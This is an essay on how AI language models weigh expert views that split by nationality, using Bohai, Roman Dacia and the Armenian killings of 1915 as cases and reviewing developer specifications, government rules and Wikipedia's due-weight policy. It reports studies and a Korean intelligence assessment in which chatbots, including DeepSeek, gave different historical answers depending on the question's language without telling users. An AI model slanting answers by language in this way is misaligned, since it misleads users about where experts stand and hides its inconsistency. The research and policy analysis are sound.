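# Which experts an AI model should defer to when experts divide by nationality

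## What the problem is and which answers have been proposed

Experts on the same subject sometimes divide by country. Korean and Chinese historians disagree about medieval Manchuria, and Romanian and Hungarian historians disagree about the early population of Transylvania. Knowing where a historian works is often enough to guess what they conclude. People on both sides of the border ask AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about these subjects. A model can rarely settle such a question from the evidence alone, so it relies on what experts have concluded. Its answer therefore gives each country's experts some weight, whether or not anyone chose that weight.

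### One question, two national answers

Korean and Chinese historians disagree about whether Bohai, which existed from 698 to 926 on land now in northeast China, North Korea and the Russian Far East, was a Korean state. Korean historians generally treat it as the successor of Goguryeo, an older kingdom that they count as Korean, and regard Bohai and the southern kingdom of Silla as the two Korean states of the period. Chinese historians generally treat it as a local polity of the Mohe, a Tungusic people, under the authority of China's Tang dynasty. In *The problem of understanding of the political status of Bohai state* (2014), Alexander Kim, a historian at Far Eastern Federal University in Russia, reports that almost all scholars outside China regard Bohai as a kingdom, while almost all Chinese scholars regard it as a provincial power.

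Much of the argument is over one term in the *Old Book of Tang*, a Chinese dynastic history, which describes Bohai's founder as a *biezhong* (literally a "separate kind") of Goguryeo. Korean historians take this to mean a branch of the Goguryeo people, while Chinese and Japanese researchers take it to mean people distinct from Goguryeo. The later *New Book of Tang* ties the founder more closely to the Mohe. Han Ciu-cheol, who writes on the make-up of Bohai's population, observes that Chinese historians often cite the New Book and Korean historians the Old. Bohai's political status is also hard to determine. By Kim's account, it was formally a vassal of the Tang but ran its own foreign policy, and its rulers called themselves emperors at home. Claims about Bohai also affect arguments over the present border between China and Korea, which makes the dispute more heated.

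Suppose a student asks a chatbot whose history Bohai belongs to. Any answer weights the two groups of historians, starting with its choice of name. "Bohai" is the modern Chinese reading of two characters and "Balhae" is the modern Korean one, and no surviving record shows how people pronounced them at the time. Western scholars outside Korean studies mostly write "Bohai", but this convention doesn't settle the dispute. If the chatbot calls the place a kingdom, it sides with most of the world against most Chinese specialists. It also has to choose which group of historians to mention first.

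People tend to give more weight to information they meet early, which psychologists call the primacy effect. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) traces it to Solomon Asch's experiments of 1946, in which people judged a person from a list of descriptive words and leaned towards the words they met first. According to *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), AI-written summaries may act as anchors, first pieces of information on which people rely too heavily, because they usually sit at the top of a search page. *First Impressions* (2026) found, in an experiment with product reviews, that an AI summary changed readers' attitudes more when they saw it before other customers' reviews than after them, while the customers' reviews had the same influence in either position. That experiment varied the position of a whole summary on a shopping page, so it applies only by analogy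 to the order of two national views within a single answer.

Keeping every argument in a text does not guarantee balance either. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read a discussion of whether a university should host a controversial speaker and rated how fairly it presented both sides. The original scored 6.46 out of 7. After a chain of AI retellings, it scored 4.46, although the same lines of argument were still there. Readers' opinions about the speaker hardly differed between the two versions, so a text can misdescribe a debate and seem lopsided to readers without changing their opinions.

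A model can also give one source more weight than another before it writes anything. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested how Google's Gemma 4 responds to two texts that contradict each other. In the test that compared the two influences directly, the prompt's label for a source moved the model's answer about four times as far as the order of the texts did. A chatbot that searches the web for Bohai may find one country's account under an official heading and the other's under a plain one, and that difference alone could lead it to favour one account.

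A model does not avoid this problem by declining to pick a side. If it gives one sentence to the Korean view and one to the Chinese view, it treats the two as equals and leaves out Russian and Japanese historians, who have views of their own.

### Deference, outsiders and national splits

Deference means believing or reporting a claim because experts hold it, without working it out from the evidence oneself. Most people defer to experts about the age of the universe, and a model defers whenever it bases an answer on "historians agree". An expert community is the group of qualified researchers in one country or one international field. It does not include the government, even if the government pays the researchers.

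Outside experts are qualified researchers from countries with no evident stake in the dispute. For Bohai, they are hard to find. Russia holds part of the old territory, and Soviet historians emphasized Bohai's independence from China during the Sino-Soviet split. Japanese historians placed Bohai in a separate "Manchurian" history when Japan had military ambitions in Manchuria. The scholar Park Jin Suk argues that Japan no longer has a territorial interest in the matter and that its historians are therefore more objective. If that is right, a country can become an outsider over time. A historian in Brazil has no stake at all but may lack a necessary qualification, such as the ability to read Classical Chinese.

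A national split is a disagreement in which an expert's country predicts their view. In a hypothetical group of 400 historians, each either accepts or rejects a claim that favours Country A. The same worldwide total could come about in at least two ways.

| Historians | With a national split: accept | With a national split: reject | If nationality did not matter: accept | If nationality did not matter: reject |
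|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (100) | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Country B (200) | 20 | 180 | 80 | 120 |
| Outside experts (100) | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| All (400) | 160 | 240 | 160 | 240 |

In both cases 40 percent of the world's historians accept the claim, but the cases differ in whether a historian's country helps predict their view. Without knowing the country, the best guess about a historian picked at random is "rejects", which is right for 240 of the 400, or 60 percent. Where there is a national split, someone who knows the country can guess "accepts" for Country A (right 90 times), "rejects" for Country B (right 180 times) and either one for the outsiders (right 50 times), and be right for 320 of the 400, or 80 percent. Where nationality does not matter, knowing the country leaves the success rate at 60 percent.

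Scholars also have ordinary disputes about Bohai, like that second case. One is over who led the people who fled east and went on to found the state, a question that affects no modern state's claim to land. One of the two Tang histories names the founder and the other names his father, but according to one theory they were the same man.

Real disputes fall between the two halves of the table, and with only ten historians on each side, a gap of two or three could easily be due to chance. Some historians also don't fit the national pattern. Kim Pusik, who compiled Korea's earliest surviving history in the twelfth century, left Bohai out of it. The modern Korean historian No T'aedon thinks it is futile to look for a single ethnic origin and link it to a present-day nation.

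Knowing that experts divide by nationality doesn't explain why they disagree. Country A's historians may have grown up with a patriotic schoolbook, or they may have the better archive and be right. Both causes can affect the same people. *Understanding the origin of the Bohai state* (2016) describes North Korean specialists as having "unique access" to archaeological and historical material while working under "unusually severe political pressures". An outsider who dismissed them would lose the evidence from their excavations, but simply believing them would mean trusting people who may not be free to disagree. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on their independence, the degree to which they reached their views separately.

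### What is particular to a model

Authors have long handled disagreements between countries' experts mostly by writing for one country at a time. Korean textbooks, for example, teach that Bohai's rulers came from Goguryeo, but pupils across the border do not read them, so nobody has to reconcile the two groups' beliefs. A language model serves both groups. Giving them the same answer may mean that at least one group hears something its teacher disputes, while giving them different answers means that the model contradicts itself without either group finding out.

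Models answer some historical questions differently depending on the language used. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. They found that a claimant was more likely to appear in an answer when the question was in the language of the claimant's country. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, found that answers changed between Romanian and Hungarian on questions such as whether the population of the Roman province of Dacia stayed after the emperor Aurelian withdrew from it.

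Some local variation is harmless. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian who asks who invented the radio may be glad to hear about Alexander Popov, the Russian claimant. But they worry that nothing tells the user the answer would have been different in another language.

Models learn from written text, and some languages have far more of it than others. Suppose that the historians of Country B, in the invented case, publish in a language with ten times as much text online as Country A's language. In a model trained on all of this text, B's view would appear in the training data far more often than the two-to-one ratio of historians would justify. How often a view appears depends on publishing, digitisation and repetition as well as expert opinion, and the text alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

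Western countries often gain from this. In tests by Guey and colleagues, English-speaking claimants such as the Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer, whatever the language of the question. The researchers also warn that models may leave out the views of communities with little writing online, even when people ask in those communities' own languages.

A model's developer has a nationality too. It hires mostly in certain places, answers to certain regulators, and would rather not offend the public in its home country. In February 2025 South Korea's intelligence agency published an assessment of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The assessment covered, among other things, the Northeast Project, a Chinese research programme on the history of the region that includes Bohai. According to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* (2025), the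 chatbot's answer referred to "various perspectives" when the agency asked in Korean, but called the project a "legitimate initiative" when it asked in English or Chinese. ChatGPT and CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, gave the same answers in every language.

This evidence is weak. The agency belongs to a state involved in the dispute, the DeepSeek model it examined is nearly two years old, and an answer can be the same in three languages and still favour one country. Guey and colleagues could not tell whether models favour claimants from the developer's own country, because only one of their disputes centred on a Chinese claimant. The suspicion applies to American and European developers as much as to Chinese ones.

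### Five candidate rules

A developer who wants to set the weights deliberately has five rules worth considering. They do not all lead to the same answer in the invented national split above.

1. Follow the worldwide majority of qualified experts. The model reports that the claim is probably false, since 240 historians reject it and 160 accept it. The mistakes of many people who work separately tend to cancel out, and the rule treats a researcher in one country exactly like a researcher in another.

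2. Follow outside experts. They divide 50 to 50, so the model reports that the matter is open. People with nothing to gain from a conclusion have less reason to bend the evidence towards it.

3. Follow the experts of the user's own country. A user in Country A hears that the claim is true and a user in Country B hears that it is false. Local scholars often know the language, the sites and the archives best, and a foreign company has a weak mandate to overrule what they teach their own public.

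4. Report the split without ruling. The user learns that 90 percent of A's historians accept the claim, that 90 percent of B's reject it and that outsiders are evenly divided. Every part of that statement is true whichever side is right, and the user keeps the decision.

5. Judge the evidence directly. The model works through the chronicles and excavation reports and gives the conclusion they best support, whatever the headcount. Experts earn deference by examining evidence in the first place, and a model can read Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Russian scholarship side by side, which few historians can do.

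### The order of work

Before choosing between these rules, we need to look at the instructions developers already give their models, because any new rule has to fit with them or replace them. We then need to separate questions of fact, such as whether the Tang court recognised Bohai's ruler as a king in 762, from questions that depend partly on what a word means, such as whether Bohai, a state that ended eleven centuries ago, was "Korean".

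Once the factual part of the question has been separated out, one can ask how much weight to give agreement within a national community of experts, and then how to combine divided opinions numerically. Some institutions have experience with parts of this. Governments have set up joint commissions of historians, international lawyers have their own ways of weighing scholars against one another, and scientific assessment bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) review research and state how certain its findings are. The next steps are to write the answer and then test whether the student in Seoul and the student in Beijing get the same one.

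## What AI developers instruct their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a model specification, which describes how their models should behave. Both documents have passages relevant to disagreements among experts. Governments have also added rules, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked for more than twenty years under a policy on how much space each view deserves.

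Many of these rules depend on how widely people accept a view. In the invented case of the 400 historians, acceptance differs between Country A, Country B, the outside experts and the world as a whole, so a rule based on acceptance gives no single result unless it specifies whose acceptance counts.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) trains its models to follow its *Model Spec*, but says that the models in use don't yet fully match it. In the version of October 27, 2025, the main passage on disagreement is "Assume an objective point of view", which separates factual questions from moral ones. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, generally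 without taking a side. But it should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

Another rule is that, on any topic with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant views fairly, make the strongest argument for each, and divide its attention among them according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support".

OpenAI does not say whether it means acceptance by the public, by all qualified researchers, or by whoever writes the sources a model regards as reliable. The passage favours views supported by reliable sources, but this doesn't help much with Bohai. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences ran the Northeast Project, and the South Korean government set up the Northeast Asian History Foundation in 2006 to research the same disputes from the Korean side. Both sides qualify if state-funded institutes count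 as reliable, but excluding such institutes would rule out many of the people who know the subject best.

It is also unclear what a model should do when acceptance and evidence conflict. "Scientific support" may mean support from scientists or support from scientific findings. The example of the Earth's shape doesn't show which is meant, because scientists and findings agree on it. The rule for topics with several perspectives lists acceptance and evidence together without ranking them. It also covers only how much space each view gets, so a model could give most of its answer to the majority view and still conclude that the minority is right.

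OpenAI's best-known example of a national difference comes under another heading, "No topic is off limits". A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI approves an answer that describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and says that China heavily censors discussion of them, keeps them out of newspapers and textbooks, and has left many younger people there unaware of what happened. OpenAI rejects an answer that declines to discuss the subject and one that describes the square as a landmark without mentioning the events of 1989.

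Hardly any historian publishing in mainland China describes a massacre at Tiananmen, so a simple count of published views there would make the event look doubtful. The sentences about censorship explain why that silence is very weak evidence. OpenAI never turns this into a general rule, however, and Tiananmen is an easy case because witnesses, photographs and diplomatic cables are plentiful. Bohai is harder because Chinese historians publish long arguments from the Tang histories, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of their agreement comes from the texts and how much from political pressure.

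### Who may change OpenAI's default

OpenAI gives each of its instructions one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside the company can override the top two. The instruction to take an objective point of view has user-level authority, so a user or a developer (a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model) can override it with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model complies, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person asking may not know about the developer's instruction.

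A Romanian schoolbook publisher could therefore build a history tutor that teaches pupils that the Roman population stayed in Dacia, and a Hungarian publisher could use the same model to build one that teaches that it left. Each pupil would hear one national view.

The rules are tighter in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI does not allow third parties to customise it in ways that introduce bias or omissions and so undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. It also commits not to let localisation (adapting a product to a country) override any principle above the guideline level. This nearly forbids the third of the five candidate rules, following the experts of the user's own country. OpenAI makes an exception for complying with local law, and promises to be open about significant changes it makes for that reason.

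"No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so the commitment on localisation does not protect it. OpenAI still gives some protection by separately forbidding the model to steer users by leaving out viewpoints or refusing controversial topics to pursue its own agenda.

OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", set out principles for conversations with teenagers, and removed guidance written for older models. The notes list no change to the wording on acceptance and evidence.

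The change on premises still matters for national splits, because people often build their own country's position into a question. "Why does China claim a Korean kingdom as its own?" presupposes that Bohai was Korean, while "How did the Tang govern their Bohai province?" presupposes that it was part of Tang China. Most Korean historians would accept the first premise and most Chinese historians the second, so a model again needs to know whose acceptance counts before it can decide which premise is unsupported.

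### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic comes closer to ranking evidence above acceptance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the model's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts it at odds with "official scientific or government bodies", and that the model should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or to placate people "epistemic cowardice", and counts them as a breach of honesty.

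The developers do not explain what counts as a good reason to favor one side. An AI model that has read every published article on Bohai may have a good reason if it notices that one side's argument rests on a mistranslation. It may also find one side more convincing only because it has read ten times as much of that side's work. The model may not be able to tell these cases apart. The developers deliberately left this open. They generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations, and they accept that this makes the model less predictable.

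On political and social topics, Askell and colleagues want people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair. They say it should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

Here too the reader has to ask who makes up the consensus. In the invented case, Countries A and B each have a consensus, but the two contradict each other, so there is no global consensus. A model that searched the literature in only one language would find a consensus and might present the matter as settled. The idea of a political spectrum has a similar weakness, because it describes divisions within a country. Conservatives and progressives in Seoul may agree about Bohai, and an answer that satisfies them both could look entirely one-sided in Beijing. The guidance acknowledges that what people consider appropriate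 varies across regions and cultures, but it gives no method for cases where two countries' experts contradict each other.

Two other parts of the constitution are more useful than the passage on politics, although both were written with other problems in mind. One concerns questions asked within a framework. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, as long as the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, if a pupil asks what a Korean textbook teaches about Bohai, Claude can tell them. But a question in Korean is not automatically a question about the Korean textbook. A model that treats the language as the framework gives contradictory answers like those Guey and colleagues found for inventions.

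The other part is an exercise for judging risky requests. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its way of responding is more like a policy than a single choice. Of 1,000 people who ask whose history Bohai belongs to, some will be Korean, some Chinese and some neither. An answer that the model would be uncomfortable giving to all of them probably relies on one group's assumptions.

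Businesses that build on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics. The constitution's example is one-sided material for debate practice. Operators cannot make Claude give users false information that could deceive them. The Romanian publisher could therefore have the tutor leave out the Hungarian argument, but could not have it invent an inscription. The publisher is more likely to have the tutor state the Romanian conclusion as fact, and whether that is false information depends on the point in dispute.

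Commentary from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2023 constitution referred to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version never uses the term "human rights", although it covers several of the same values. The declaration would not have settled who founded Bohai, but it was an international reference point for moral questions that governments from many regions had endorsed, and nothing in the 2026 text replaces it.

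These gaps may also affect other companies' models. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the constitution and discussion of it to spread through future models' training data.

### What the American and Chinese governments require

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for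 them or can readily see them.

The order applies only to federal purchasing. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts, ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how the model works, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets a seller meet the neutrality condition partly by disclosing its model's instructions, which gives developers another reason to publish a specification.

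The American conditions do not depend on whether a claim is accepted. If historians contradict one another, the model should admit uncertainty, which resembles the fourth candidate rule, reporting the disagreement without taking a side. But the order does not specify how many dissenters make information contradictory, or from which countries. It also decides some disputes in advance by naming diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of dogma and listing unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. Psychologists and sociologists in many countries study both concepts and disagree about them. When a government classifies a research topic as ideology, it gives less weight to the researchers who take that topic seriously, whatever their evidence.

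China's rules go much further and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. The measures also call for accurate and reliable output and for truthful, objective and diverse training data.

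*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, turned these duties into tests. Providers must keep at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's history, ethnic groups and geography, among other subjects. The model therefore has to answer many questions about Chinese history rather than decline them all, and its answers must stay within the limits on content.

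An answer that puts Bohai outside Chinese history touches on territory and ethnic unity, so a cautious provider has a reason to avoid it even if no official has ever mentioned Bohai. When a Chinese chatbot agrees with Chinese historians, readers therefore can't tell from the answer whether it followed their scholarship or the state's limits. The measures cover services in mainland China, but if a company trains one model for every market, they may also affect the answers users get abroad. The Korean intelligence agency's report on DeepSeek is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

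OpenAI's exception for local law matters here because a developer may have to suspend even a careful rule about experts in any country whose government forbids the conclusion those experts reach.

### Wikipedia's due weight

Wikipedia's editors have given the clearest answer to whose acceptance counts. Under the site's neutral point of view policy, an article should represent every significant view published in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources, a principle editors call "due weight". The beliefs of the general public and of Wikipedia's own editors do not count. The main article may omit a view held by a tiny minority.

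Wikipedia's policies also favor acceptance over evidence when the two conflict. The neutrality policy excludes the view of a tiny minority from the main article even if it is true and an editor can prove it. A related policy forbids original research, so an editor who finds a decisive document in an archive has to wait until a reliable publisher prints the finding.

The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described a drawback of deferring to the majority of published sources in *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), an essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education. He had spent years studying the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago. Wikipedia's article said that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bomb. He corrected the article because he had read the trial record, which contained chemical evidence and testimony from more than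 a hundred witnesses. Other editors reversed his changes because most published histories supported the old version. When he tried again after publishing his own book, they told him that one book was still a minority view. One editor explained that if every historian but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to report that most historians call it green.

The rule is sensible for Wikipedia because its editors are mostly anonymous, and many people who claim to have proof that the experts are wrong are themselves wrong. Editors who cannot judge a trial record can still check what historians have published. An AI company needs this rule less because its model can read the trial record, though the model can also misread it and repeat the mistake to millions of people.

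Due weight works less well between countries. Wikipedia has a separate edition for each language, and each edition's editors choose their own sources. English Wikipedia prefers sources in English when they are as good and as relevant as those in another language. For Bohai, this favours the few scholars who write about it in English. An edition can also diverge from outside scholarship. A 2021 assessment published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found that a small group of administrators had controlled the Croatian edition for about a decade and slanted articles towards nationalist views, including on Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War. Readers who relied on that edition would have found a consensus that historians elsewhere did not share.

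### When acceptance and evidence disagree

The main objection to all rules of this kind is that they substitute popularity for truth. A view's acceptance is evidence for it only to the extent that people accepted it because of the evidence. Acceptance can lag behind new findings and can vary by country for reasons that have little to do with the subject.

In a Western example from geology, most American geologists from the 1920s rejected the idea that continents move, while some prominent researchers elsewhere, such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain, argued for it. A model trained on the American literature in 1940 would have reported a near-consensus that continents don't move, which is wrong. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes traces much of the American resistance to how geologists there thought science should be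 done. Evidence from the sea floor persuaded most of them in the 1960s.

To see how the five texts differ, suppose archaeologists in Country A dig up a securely dated inscription that strongly supports the disputed claim. They have published it, but few historians have responded, so the count remains 160 for and 240 against.

| Text | Whose acceptance counts | What the inscription changes |
|---|---|---|
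| OpenAI, Model Spec | Not stated | The claim comes first if the model treats the question as factual; under the rule for several perspectives, nothing settles the conflict |
| Askell and colleagues, constitution | Not stated | The model may side with the 160 if it judges the inscription a good enough reason |
| US order of 2025 | Nobody's | The model should aim for historical accuracy and admit that the information conflicts |
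| China's measures of 2023 | Nobody's | It counts only if the resulting answer stays within the content limits |
| Wikipedia's due weight | Reliable published sources | The article mentions it, but the majority view keeps more space until other historians accept the find |

The developers give several reasons for holding back their models' own judgment. OpenAI regards forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and wants an assistant that helps humanity without shaping it. It says its approach is influenced by scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse, and accepts that some people will object when the model stays neutral on things they find morally wrong. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also argues against AI controlled by a small group. Askell and colleagues worry that, because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own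 views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make everyone's opinions more alike.

These are good arguments against a model that pushes its own conclusions, but weaker ones for deferring to the majority of experts, because whoever chooses which experts to count also shapes what users believe. If a model reports that "most historians" reject a claim, and B's historians are the majority only because B is a larger country with more universities, the model has influenced its users while appearing neutral. Not specifying the group makes this worse, because the training data then determines which experts are counted.

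OpenAI could fix part of this by specifying that a claim must be accepted among researchers who can read the original sources and are free to publish what they find. For Bohai, this would bring in Russian and Japanese specialists and give less weight to North Korean historians' agreement.

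## Separating the facts in dispute from the labels and the values

Choosing the right group of experts doesn't help much if the question mixes things that different groups know about. Answering "Was the killing of Armenians in 1915 genocide?" requires knowing what happened during the deportations from eastern Anatolia, understanding the 1948 Genocide Convention and, for many people who ask, taking a view about blame. A historian of the Ottoman Empire has no special authority on the convention, and few international lawyers can read Ottoman Turkish.

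A model should therefore begin by rewriting the question as a list of smaller claims and marking each one as fact, classification or value.

A factual claim is about what happened or what caused it. The experts on it are the people who work with the relevant evidence, such as documents, bones and testimony. A classification claim is about which label fits agreed facts, and the authority on it is whoever maintains the label's definition. Lawyers and courts do this for legal terms, though lawyers also disagree about how to read treaties, and researchers do it for the terms of their own field. Nobody in particular does it for an everyday word such as "Korean". A value claim is about what is right or wrong, or what people owe one another. Historians can explain what an apology would be for, but their opinions on whether to make one deserve no more weight than those of other people who know the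 facts.

What a headcount of experts means depends on whether they disagree about a fact or a label. Suppose 240 of 400 historians reject a claim that favours Country A. If the claim is that a king paid tribute in a certain year, their rejection is evidence about whether he did. Now suppose the claim is that an old kingdom "belonged to" Country A's history, and all 400 agree on who ruled it, who paid tribute to whom and which languages people spoke. In that case, the count is evidence only of how historians in each country use the phrase "belonged to".

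### The Armenians in 1915

In June 2026 Israel's government made a decision about these killings. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye rejects Israeli decision on 1915 events* (2026) and the Armenian outlet PanARMENIAN's *Erdogan slams Israel's Armenian Genocide recognition* both covered Turkey's response. The two headlines show which label each side prefers, but not whether the sides disagree over what happened.

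They agree on more than the headlines suggest. The International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), a nonprofit organisation in New York, arranged a legal analysis at the request of a commission of Turks and Armenians. In ICTJ's *The Applicability of the United Nations Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2002), independent lawyers divided genocide by killing into four elements:

1. the perpetrator killed one or more people;
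2. the victims belonged to a national, ethnic, racial or religious group;
3. the perpetrator intended to destroy that group, in whole or in part, as such;
4. the killing belonged to a clear pattern of similar acts, or could itself destroy the group.

The lawyers found that every account they reviewed, including Turkish ones, supported all of these except intent. Writers who resist the word "genocide" still accept most of the events. In *What Is Genocide?*, Gunter (2013) grants that nobody can deny the disaster and asks only whether it fits the definition. In an article for the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, the political scientist Guenter Lewy writes that historians do not dispute the deportations and mass deaths, and that the key question is premeditation.

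The official Turkish position appears in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Events of 1915 and the Turkish-Armenian Controversy over History* and in *Questions & Answers*, on a government website. These pages show what official historians defend, but not how many Turkish historians privately agree. The best-known dissenter is the Turkish historian Taner Akçam. For scholarship elsewhere, a good starting point is Ronald Grigor Suny's article *Armenian Genocide* in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Suny is an American historian of Armenian descent.

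| Claim | Official Turkish account | Turkish scholars who depart from it | Scholars elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government deported Armenians (fact) | Yes, it "relocated" about 702,900 for military reasons | Yes; Akçam estimates about 1.2 million | Yes; Raymond Kévorkian estimates 850,000 in 1915–16 |
| Number of deaths (fact) | About 300,000 | Fuat Dündar: about 664,000 by the end of 1918 | Suny: 600,000 to 1 million, as a conservative range; some go to 1.5 million |
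| Perpetrators intended to destroy the Armenians as a group (fact, with a legal threshold) | No | Akçam: yes | Nearly all say yes, and debate when and why |
| The events meet the 1948 definition (classification) | No, and only a competent court could decide | Akçam: yes | Most say yes; a few, such as Gunter, question it |
| The term can describe events before 1948 (classification) | Not legally, because the treaty is not retroactive | Akçam uses it | Most use it; lawyers disagree about the legal consequences |

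#### Deportations and deaths

Nobody in this debate denies the deportations, but the parties disagree about how extensive they were. *Questions & Answers* describes a transfer limited to areas of military operations. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledges that the order also covered some Armenians who lived away from the front, on suspicion of collaboration. Suny describes deportations from towns throughout the country, with soldiers guarding the convoys while irregular fighters, some released from prison for the purpose, attacked them.

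Historians can check some of this against the perpetrators' own records. Talat Pasha, the interior minister who organised the deportations, kept a private record book. According to an extract from Suny's book in The Daily Beast, *Yes, the Slaughter of the Armenians Was Genocide* (2015), the record book lists 924,158 deported Armenians and leaves out more than a dozen places. Even with those omissions, its total is about 220,000 higher than the official Turkish figure today.

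Estimates of the Armenian death toll depend largely on the starting population figure. *Questions & Answers* starts from an Ottoman census figure of 1,295,000 and cites an Armenian leader who reported in Paris after the war that 280,000 had stayed and 700,000 had fled abroad. Subtracting both leaves 315,000, close to the 300,000 deaths that Talat mentioned in a speech in 1918. But Talat distrusted the census and put the Armenian population at 1.5 million. The same subtraction from his figure gives 520,000 deaths, and from the Armenian patriarchate's count of 1,915,858 it gives about 936,000. Dündar also starts from 1.5 million but estimates 836,000 survivors, which leaves 664,000 dead.

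This is a factual dispute that demographers can narrow. It hardly affects the label, because the treaty sets no minimum number of victims. People can mistake an argument about the count for a disagreement about whether the mass killing happened, as with the death toll at Nanjing.

#### Intent

Most of the argument is about intent. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs holds that no authentic evidence shows a premeditated government plan to kill Armenians, and attributes the deaths to banditry, revenge, famine, epidemics and a collapsing state. *Questions & Answers* adds two arguments. The first is that Ottoman military courts sentenced 67 people to death in 1915–16 for offences that included attacks on the convoys, which a state that wanted the deportees dead would be unlikely to do. The second is that after the war Britain held 144 Ottoman officials on Malta for more than two years, found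 no evidence against them and released them without trial.

Neither argument is very strong. A government can punish people for robbing or killing on their own initiative and still intend the deportees to die. The failure to prosecute on Malta shows that British officials had limited evidence by 1921, because Ottoman officials had destroyed incriminating papers.

The evidence on the other side has grown. Clark University's *Taner Akçam unearths evidence of Ottoman decision to 'annihilate' Armenians* describes two letters, dated March 3 and April 7, 1915, which report that the ruling party had decided to annihilate the Armenians and not let a single one remain. Akçam matched the signatures to those of Bahaettin Şakir, a head of the paramilitary Special Organization. He also found documents in the Ottoman archives in which provincial governors openly discussed extermination. These documents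 date the first local decisions to December 1914.

Scholars also disagree about whether a separate set of telegrams, attributed to Talat and ordering killings, is authentic. Two Turkish writers, Şinasi Orel and Süreyya Yuca, argued in 1983 that the telegrams were forged. Akçam defends them in *Killing Orders*, and Lütem and Alpogan (2018) dispute his case in *Review Essay*. This too is a question of fact, because specialists can compare signatures, ciphers and dates. But the case for intent doesn't depend on the answer. The ICTJ lawyers wrote years before Akçam published either study, and used diplomats' memoirs, survivors' accounts, court records and historians' work. They still thought the most reasonable conclusion was that at least some perpetrators had genocidal intent.

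The official denial is also narrower than it looks, because it disputes a premeditated government plan, which is only one way for intent to exist. The treaty covers private individuals as well as rulers, and it doesn't require long preparation. Suny thinks the policy began haphazardly and turned into genocide after a disastrous defeat by Russia in early 1915, so disproving a long-laid plan wouldn't refute his account.

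The evidence on the deportations, the mass killing and the intent behind it is one-sided, and so is scholarship outside Turkey. According to The Christian Century's review of *They Can Live in the Desert but Nowhere Else*, few people outside Turkey deny the scale of the violence or the perpetrators' intent, and the open questions are why and when. The Middle East Forum's *Backgrounder* is better evidence because the Forum has given sceptics such as Lewy and Gunter a platform, yet *Backgrounder* concedes that the weight of scholarship has "tilted decidedly" towards deliberate extermination. Lewy and Gunter are both American, so nationality does not predict every view, but little dissent remains outside Turkey.

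#### The legal term, and what people owe

The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the word genocide "factually problematic, morally unsound and legally unfounded". These are, in order, a factual claim, a value claim and a classification claim, and each needs a different reply.

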